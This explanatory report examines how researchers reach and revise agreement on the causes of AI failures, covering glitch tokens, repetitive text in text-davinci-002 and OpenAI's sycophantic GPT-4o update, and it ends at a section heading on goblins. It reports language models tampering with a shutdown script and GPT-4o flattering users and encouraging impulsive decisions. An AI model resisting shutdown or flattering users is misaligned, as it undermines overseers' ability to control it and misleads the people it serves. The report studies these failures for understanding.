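# How Quickly Researchers Agree on the Causes of AI Failures, and How Long the Agreement Lasts

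## What it means to agree on the cause of an AI failure

AI systems sometimes fail in ways that their developers did not expect and cannot at first explain. A recurring failure of this kind is called a failure mode, and specialists usually propose several competing theories about its cause. They have sometimes settled on one theory within weeks and sometimes argued for more than a decade. Occasionally they have accepted an explanation and later abandoned it.

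In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had tampered with a shutdown script. The experimenters had given the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. One possible explanation was that the models had something like a survival drive. Another was that they had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority.

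That argument mixes three questions. The first is whether the behaviour occurs, which researchers can observe by running the test many times and counting. The second is what causes the behaviour, and any answer to that is an explanation. The third is what to call it. Two researchers can agree that the models were trying to finish the maths and still disagree about the term "self-preservation", because one reserves it for a goal that a model carries from task to task, while the other thinks that avoiding shutdown for the sake of any task is already the thing to worry about. Running the experiment more times will not settle their disagreement, because it is about how to use a word.

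### Agreement and its dates

In this report, consensus means that most specialists treat an explanation as settled and build on it instead of testing it. The philosopher Dellsén argues in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that no single number sets the threshold for consensus. A split of 51 to 49 is only a bare majority, but requiring unanimity would rule out the reported 97% agreement that humans are warming the climate. Influence may also matter. If the people who shape a field's research all endorse a theory, it can be natural to call that a consensus even when many of their colleagues dissent.

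Dellsén also distinguishes belief from acceptance, which is a policy of treating a claim as true in a given context. A scientist can base predictions on a theory while thinking it far-fetched. For AI failures, acceptance is easier to observe than belief because it shows in people's work, as when an engineer designs a fix based on the explanation or a later paper cites it in the introduction before turning to another topic.

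Time to convergence is the time from the first public report of a failure to the point where specialists widely treat one explanation as settled. Durability is how long that consensus then survives new tests, models and definitions. In an invented example, a chatbot slips into French when people ask it for recipes, and specialists come to blame bilingual cookery pages in its training data. If later work confirms this for small models but not for large ones, the explanation has narrowed in scope but still holds for small models. If removing the pages makes no difference to any model, specialists will have to abandon the explanation, which counts as a reversal.

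Three dates determine the speed and durability of agreement in each case: the first public report, the first explanation that specialists widely relied on, and the first serious challenge to that explanation. A challenge doesn't necessarily end the agreement, so if the explanation survives, the time after the challenge also counts toward durability.

Only the date of the first report is usually firm. Oxford University Press' *How to identify a scientific fact* (2022) says that nobody has a good account of when a theory becomes a fact. It recalls that the biologist Ernst Mayr found this gap frustrating, and that a UN climate report author asked where "very high confidence" ends and "established fact" begins. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure the transition in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They mapped which papers cite which,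 and found that as a consensus forms, divisions within the literature have less and less effect on the shape of the citation network. Their cases included the findings that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. The method suits a large literature, but some AI failures have produced only a handful of papers and blog posts. Companies may also know the cause of a failure well before they publish it. Any date for agreement is therefore a judgement, accurate to within weeks for the quick cases and perhaps a year or two for the slow ones.

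### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and training sets the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, describes the difficulty that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

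Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the network predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the training procedure adjusts the weights θ to make the sum $\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ as large as possible on average, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. This trains the model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. For a leading model, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but nothing in its training ensures that it will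 follow an instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Here the dataset consists of example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. The network still predicts the next token, but it now learns to imitate the assistant.

Some qualities are hard to teach by example, since there is no single correct way to be polite or to strike the right tone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. People mark which of two answers they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is therefore trained on an approximation of human judgement,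 and a fault in the approximation can become a fault in the chatbot. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer.

A failure can enter at any of these stages, or later, when a company adds filters and other software around the model and keeps adjusting it after release. Whether outsiders can find out where it entered depends on what the developer shares. Anyone can download, inspect and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer usually keeps the training code and data private. Fully open models, which include the code and data, are less common. With a closed model, outsiders can do little more than send queries and read the answers, although some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface.

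| What an outsider can do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it and record the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it | Sometimes, through the developer's interface | Yes | Yes |
| Read and alter its internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a working copy after the developer withdraws it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the pretraining and fine-tuning data | No | Usually no | Yes |

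In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat access to a model's internals and access to information about its development as separate, each allowing tests that the other does not. A researcher who has only the weights can study the finished network at any level of detail but has to infer what happened during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Some developers also publish the base model, which lets outsiders at least check whether a failure was present before fine-tuning began.

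Query access has limits even for studying behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that an outsider who sees only a system's answers cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a puzzling refusal might come from either. Researchers who want to look inside a model have to use open-weight ones, which trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whether a finding about one kind of model holds for the other has to be settled case by case.

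### Evidence about causes

Suppose researchers want to test the theory about bilingual cookery pages. The easiest evidence to get is a correlation, such as finding that, among ten chatbots, those trained on the most bilingual recipes slip into French most often. This is also the weakest evidence, because a confound (a second factor that varies with the supposed cause) could produce the same result. For example, the chatbots with the most bilingual recipes might all come from one French company, whose human raters liked French answers.

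A successful prediction on new models is stronger evidence, since it could have failed. Researchers might learn that an unreleased chatbot was trained on many bilingual recipes, predict that it will slip into French, and be right. But the French company may have made that chatbot too, so the recipes might not be the cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives an example from networks that process strings of brackets. An internal pattern was associated with a rule about nesting, and it helped predict how the networks would behave on unfamiliar data. Yet blocking the pattern could strengthen the behaviour that matched the rule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the pattern caused that behaviour.

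An intervention test changes the supposed cause and checks whether the failure changes as predicted. For example, a team trains the same chatbot with and without the bilingual recipes, and only the version with the recipes slips into French. The French raters can't have caused the difference, because both versions had them. But interventions have side effects, such as removing a good deal of French along with the recipes. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, therefore treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence and applies six types to the same internal states.

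The strongest support for a proposed cause is a mechanism inside the network that links it to the failure. In the invented case, researchers find a group of units that responds to the layout of a recipe and raises the probability of French words. They test whether the group is necessary for the behaviour by switching it off, which stops the slips. They also test whether it is sufficient by switching it on during a chat about cars, which produces the slips.

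*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) orders such evidence on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which means that A and B tend to occur together. The next is intervention, which means that changing A changes B. The highest is the counterfactual, which means that changing A would have changed B in one particular instance. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, so even a very accurate forecast is evidence only of association. Explaining why a chatbot failed in one particular conversation requires a counterfactual claim, and Joshi and colleagues think most claims of that kind are very hard to verify.

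They are also wary of talk about "the" mechanism. Disabling a set of components may change the behaviour on the prompts that researchers tried, but other components might be able to do the same job, and the result might not hold for other prompts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a related trap, in which an edit to one part of a network changes the output through a dormant parallel pathway, so researchers credit the wrong part. The order from correlation to mechanism ranks kinds of evidence by the most each can show, so a careful intervention test can still outweigh a hasty claim about mechanism.

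Other people then have to check the work. Reproduction reruns the original code on the original data, while replication tests the claim again with a new implementation, model or dataset. The difference matters when there is a confound. If every chatbot in the original dataset came from the French company, a perfect reproduction will repeat the mistake, but a replication with chatbots from elsewhere may expose it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some disciplines use the two terms in opposite senses, and in 2016 the main American society for computer science had adopted definitions that reversed the usage of many other fields. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, define the terms much as they are defined here. They call replication "highly understudied" in machine learning,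 probably because rewriting someone else's method from scratch takes so much labour.

### What might set the pace

Access to the system may affect how quickly researchers agree on a cause. Scientists seldom examine all the evidence for a theory themselves. Dellsén describes how a conclusion can spread quickly from a small group that has examined the evidence, if its members agree, publish their findings and have everyone else's trust. When a company is the only one able to inspect its model, it is such a group. It may find the cause in its own records within days, but outsiders then have to decide whether to believe it.

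Another factor is whether a decisive test exists, meaning an experiment that someone can run and for which the rival theories predict different results. Retraining the chatbot without recipes is such a test for the recipe theory and the rater theory. Other rival theories may never differ in their predictions. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the interactions available. If two explanations fall into the same class, more data of the same kind will not help researchers choose between them.

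Shared definitions could matter because, as the shutdown dispute shows, people who use the same word for different things may keep disagreeing after experiments have settled all they can. Incentives could have conflicting effects. The National Academies describe how competition for jobs, grants and space in prestigious journals tempts researchers to overstate their results, and how positive findings are easier to publish than negative ones. These pressures favour bold explanations over patient checks of old ones, though they also reward researchers who refute a famous claim. Companies also have an interest in which explanation of a failure the public believes.

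When developers replace models quickly, explanations of a failure might go untested, or they might be tested more rigorously, since researchers can try to replicate findings on each new model. The company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, so the failure may disappear before outsiders have finished studying it. A faulty open-weight model stays available for as long as someone keeps a copy, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

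The effects of these candidate factors are hard to separate. Closed models tend to combine poor access, strong commercial incentives and frequent updates, so each factor may confound the others. Nobody can rerun a past dispute with the weights made public, so comparing cases shows mostly association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

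## Glitch tokens: an explanation found within weeks that lasted

Early in 2023, two researchers reported that certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", caused bizarre behaviour in OpenAI's language models. When a user asked a model to repeat one of these strings, it might say that it could not hear, produce an unrelated word or insult the user. People came to call the strings glitch tokens. Within weeks, most people discussing them had accepted the explanation that the strings had rarely or never appeared in the models' training data.

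### Tokens and embeddings

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Developers usually build a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, each a character or part of one, and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Common words become single tokens, but so do other strings that are frequent enough in that text, such as the username of someone who posts constantly on a forum.

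The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 numbers per token, so each embedding is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. The points start in random places, and training moves them until related words tend to lie close together. To predict the next token, the model uses output embeddings to score every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same set of embeddings for input and output, while GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary, has two separate sets.

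### The first report

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, during a training programme in AI safety research. They had sorted embeddings into clusters of related tokens and were looking up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few strings, including "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing even though they had nothing to do with the clusters. Web searches turned up little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the strings and found that it could not repeat them. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, it reliably answered "distribute".

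In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe how they then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They retried the few thousand suspicious ones on ChatGPT, which left 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", because many were fragments that the model completed, such as "bsite", which it returned as "website". The other 133 produced stranger responses. When given "guiActiveUn", GPT-3 answered "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half. They had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so the same prompt should have produced the same answer every time.

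Rumbelow and Watkins published their post on the forum LessWrong on 5 February 2023, according to the forum's index page, *Glitch Tokens*. The post included their explanation, which they called possible and partial. A few people already knew about the most famous glitch token. In a Twitter thread of 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user mentioned that an earlier OpenAI model reliably replaced it with "disperse". On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins added that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although the GPT-3 version still misbehaved.

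### How a token goes untrained

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from a broad scrape of the web and then trained the models on more carefully selected text. A string could therefore be common enough in the scrape to get its own token but rare or absent in the training text.

If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding is never used during training, so training does not adjust it in response to errors. The embedding stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that reduces weights slightly at every step. When a user later types the token's text, the network receives a vector it has never learned to process.

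The output embedding has a different history. Let $u_i$ be the output embedding of token $i$, and $h$ the vector that the network computes from the preceding text. The token's score is $u_i \cdot h$, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}.$$

Whenever some other token comes next, the simplest form of training changes $u_i$ by $-\eta\, p_i h$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. An absent token is never the correct answer, so every step pushes its output embedding away from $h$ and makes the token less likely. All absent tokens receive similar pushes, so they drift in a similar direction. This is why a model has trouble producing a glitch token as well as reading one. As a commenter pointed out under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read and produce tokens, so the idea that these embeddings stay near their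 starting values is too simple for that model.

### The first checks

Outsiders could start testing the explanation at once, because GPT-2 and GPT-J were open-weight models and their vocabulary was public. The day after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported a repetition test in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave it a new string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model copied 18 of the 85, and the largest copied 43. The nonsense strings were a control, and they show that strange-looking text is harmless when the tokenizer can split it into familiar pieces.

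Readers also traced many of the strings to their sources. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) reports that "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and several others were the names of Reddit users on the leaderboard of r/counting, where members count upwards one comment at a time. These users had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Their names would therefore be frequent in raw Reddit data, but such comments are an obvious thing to filter out before training a model. Other tokens came from Minecraft logs, the game Kerbal Space Program and what looked like the back end of an online dress shop. A string's origin shows how it could have entered the vocabulary, but not that the string was missing from the training text, which OpenAI had not released.

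Some commenters suspected hubness, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which a few points are the nearest neighbours of many others. Hubness may explain why the strings kept appearing near cluster centres, but it explains the failures less well. In the largest GPT-2 model, glitch tokens tend to lie unusually far from the centre of the whole set, and the model still copied only half of them. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is a glitch token, guessed that OpenAI had deliberately removed text about him after a model defamed him. Others disputed this, and even if he was right, the token would still have been rare in the model's training data.

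Another post, *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023), addressed why models could not produce the tokens. If a token's output embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be the highest. When tested with random directions, 510 tokens never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 strangest ones. In a control with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times. The geometry therefore accounts for many glitch tokens but leaves 48 of the 133 unexplained.

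### The systematic test

By May 2024 the explanation had become part of the definition. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes glitch tokens as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from training, whereas LessWrong's index page defines them by the anomalous output they cause. Including the cause in the definition is a good sign that specialists had accepted the explanation. It could also hide counterexamples, because a common token that misbehaved would no longer count as a glitch token. Land and Bartolo reduced this risk by measuring the embeddings and the behaviour separately.

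Their method first ranks tokens by how under-trained they look. For models with separate input embeddings, it uses the length of each embedding, since weight decay or a small starting value should leave unseen tokens with short ones. For models with a single set, it averages the embeddings of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$, then calculates each token's cosine distance from it:

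$$1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

The distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way, as expected if unseen tokens drift together. Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce a normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

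They found under-trained tokens in all 24 open-weight models for which they reported results, from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in the smaller of two Gemma models from Google. The total is 11,210, counting a token once for each model in which it failed. Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary.

The most direct evidence came from OLMo, a model whose training text is public. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token appeared in that text, and the counts correlated strongly with their measures across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of only the top 2%. The test confirmed 191, more than 90% of which were in the top 2%.

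Several models share a vocabulary but learned from different text, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Vocabulary | Model | Training text compared with the vocabulary's source | Confirmed, out of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | Closer | 49 |
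| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Closer | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Further away | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | Further away | 200 |

The mismatch explanation predicts this pattern. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. Comparing models is weaker evidence than an intervention test, because the models also differ in design and training. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the larger one had 800 confirmed tokens and the smaller one had 3,161, so something besides vocabulary must matter.

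Land and Bartolo also found a cause of under-training that requires no mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces from which it builds longer tokens. Once "TheNitromeFan" is a token, the tokenizer rarely produces "TheNitrome" on its own, so the model seldom sees it. Even GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on well-matched text, had under-trained fragments such as "FFIRMED". The consensus that under-training causes the failures is therefore better supported than the original account of how tokens become under-trained, which explains only some of them.

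The first step of that account does have direct support from StarCoder2, a programming model whose developers published the text used to build its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several of the model's under-trained tokens to single documents, including a list of Wordle solutions that contributed words from Swiss German dialects.

The researchers could test closed models only by querying them. Because OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, they could take tokens that had failed in open-weight models and try them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, which introduced new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. The February 2023 patch had dealt with the strings people were complaining about, but it did not prevent the same problem in later vocabularies.

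New models still showed the failure in 2025. In January, a LessWrong post reported anomalous tokens in V3 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released only weeks earlier. The forum also reviewed its 2023 posts, with results in February 2025. One reviewer of the original post by Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that "we now understand the mechanism", and gave the same explanation, that the tokens were rare or absent in training.

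### What the explanation leaves open

The LessWrong contributor Lao Mein made the main attempt to revise the explanation. For *Glitch Token Catalog* (2024), Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, and found that most known glitch tokens were indeed rare in it. One exception was a full stop followed by an opening square bracket, which was on the original list of glitch tokens but appeared in 20,604 of the 20,610 files.

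Lao Mein proposed that whether a token causes glitches depends on how useful it is in its context. A Japanese word in the middle of an English sentence does little to help GPT-2 predict the words that follow, so the model learns to ignore it and then answers oddly when asked about it. This would widen the explanation from tokens that a model rarely saw to tokens from which it learned little. The evidence is informal, though, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had already described the punctuation tokens as borderline cases.

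Researchers still cannot explain why a given token produced a given output. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the GPT-3 responses they collected contained the fragment "newcom", an ordinary token that the models could repeat without trouble. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern. GPT-3's embeddings were private, and OpenAI has since retired the version they tested, so outsiders can no longer investigate. No one has traced the string "?????-?????-", which led GPT-3 to call Watkins an idiot. Rumbelow and Watkins could only guess that answers varied at temperature zero because tiny rounding errors determined which of several outputs with almost equal scores was chosen.

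Under-training would explain some of this unpredictability. If an embedding is largely an accident of its starting value, different models should respond to the same token in different ways, as they did with "distribute" and "disperse". The "newcom" responses are harder to explain, because many unrelated tokens led to the same fragment. They suggest that something specific to GPT-3 shaped its output once an under-trained token had disrupted it. The explanation is therefore incomplete about what a model does after the disruption, but this gives no reason to doubt that under-training caused the disruption. Stronger evidence against the explanation would be a large set of tokens that appeared often in a model's training data, in informative contexts, but that the model still could not repeat.

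## Failures that only the developer could explain: repetitive text, flattery and goblins

Outsiders could test the explanation of glitch tokens because OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights and vocabulary. They had much less information about why one of the company's models kept repeating itself, why another began flattering users after an update, and why several successive models kept mentioning goblins. Anyone could observe these failures, but the evidence about their causes was in OpenAI's records.

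### Repetitive text and the wrong training method

In late 2022 a researcher writing as janus published a long set of observations about text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words each time, saying that there was no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model tended to return to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

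The model was also bad at choosing randomly. When janus asked for a random number up to 100, an older model called davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42. The newer model strongly favoured 97, and it stayed biased even when the prompt described a fair die. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text usually turned to nonsense before it departed from the stock answer. janus called the behaviour mode collapse, a term borrowed from an older type of image generator that tends to produce only a few kinds of picture.

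The post's original title named RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI had not used RLHF to train this model. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models it had trained with RLHF in a published paper and for the models it offered to customers, including text-davinci-002. A side note in a company blog post said that the customer versions used a "similar but slightly different" method, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. RLHF also seemed a plausible cause because reinforcement learning often narrows what a system does.

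janus had talked about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained it, and janus later suspected that their silence had passed for confirmation. The correction came after several credible sources told janus that the premise was false. janus announced it in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which was online by 23 November 2022, when another post linked to it. An editor who had promoted the original post on the forum commented that they probably would not have done so had they known.

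OpenAI then published an index of its models, which listed the method for text-davinci-002 as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with RLHF. The data-labelling company Scale AI described the same difference in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, citing the index.

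The index settled which method OpenAI had used, but RLHF could still have been involved indirectly. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs might have given text-davinci-002 the same tendencies. OpenAI did not publish the outputs or identify the models that produced them, so outsiders could not check.

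They could still compare the two finished models. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, repeated some of the tests. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97, and the researchers found no consistent pattern across four prompts in which model was most confident. They also revisited a story about a chatbot's lawyer, whose narrator kept walking out in janus's tests. The older davinci model, which had no instruction training, wrote someone leaving in six of ten attempts.

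The Conjecture researchers tested only four prompts, and at first they used the wrong base model for comparison, which commenters corrected. A more serious objection was that they had measured confidence about the next token, and a model can have many options at each word and still take every story to the same place. For example, OpenAI researchers had once pushed a model too far in training towards positive text, and it ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote far more repetitive poetry than its predecessor, regardless of what the token probabilities showed.

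By then nobody still claimed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, so that explanation had been reversed. It was a separate question whether RLHF reduces variety more than supervised fine-tuning does. OpenAI's models were poorly suited to answering it because they differed in training data as well as method.

### Research on lost diversity

There are good theoretical reasons to expect RLHF to narrow a model's output. The usual version rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the best possible result under this arrangement is

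$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, training makes the better one $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 50$, the ratio is $e^{5} \approx 148$. A slight majority among human raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model.

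*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Several studies have found that variety falls even with the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, since collapse persists under careful tuning. The human ratings may contribute too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises evidence that raters prefer conventional wording even among equally correct answers, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would still push towards typical text.

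This evidence does not show that RLHF is the only cause. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer matched one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models towards one side using supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. All three methods made that side dominate the models' answers, even on topics absent from training. After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose it on nearly all new questions.

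Further training also made the models worse at arguing for the other side when told to. In the RLHF and DPO runs, this decline was greater when the penalty was weaker, as expected if stronger training caused it. Dierking and colleagues made the training signal one-sided on purpose, so their experiment shows that each method can narrow a model, but not how much each one narrows a commercial chatbot.

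*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows a more realistic case, Olmo 3, a fully open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

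| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The developers fine-tuned Think on reasoning written by only two other models, whereas Instruct learned from a broader range of sources. This comparison is confounded because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the already fine-tuned Think model. The RL-Zero results also don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because RL-Zero's rewards did not come from human preferences and it was much less accurate, scoring 50–61% on a set of school maths problems that Think answered with 93% accuracy.

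Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Wording could also become more varied while meaning became less varied. On creative writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This supports the objection that the 2023 comparison could have missed repetition because it covered only the next token.

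Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues calculated the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt would match, $C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$, where $p$ is the distribution over possible answers. They divided the model's probability by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. On opinion surveys, three of four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming problems, the initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

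These results are consistent with each other if supervised fine-tuning makes a model's answers about as varied as the ones it was trained on. Dierking and colleagues trained on one correct answer per question and got a model whose answers varied little, while Skobelev and colleagues trained on many people's answers and got a more varied model. The model outputs used to train text-davinci-002 had all earned a perfect score and could well have been similar to one another, which would explain its repetitive text without any reinforcement learning. This is the most plausible explanation of what janus observed, but confirming it would require the training data, which OpenAI kept private.

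### The flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour known as sycophancy. Late on 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

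OpenAI published its first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentioned using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, but did not say whether the update had changed how it used them or how the problem had got past its tests.

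The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much more specific. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, a different way of using the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably increased the sycophancy.

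OpenAI also described how it had missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The users' approval fits the proposed cause, because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up would also tend to prefer a flattering model in a trial.

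The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs ratings this way before, even though it had collected them for a couple of years. Outsiders could not check whether this was true.

The evidence that the update caused the sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that the thumbs signal in particular did. Restoring the old version supports blaming the update, but OpenAI reversed all the changes at once, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. OpenAI could have retrained the update without the thumbs signal and measured the sycophancy again, but its post reports no such experiment. The company called its account an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and said it had no evidence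 that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

### The goblins

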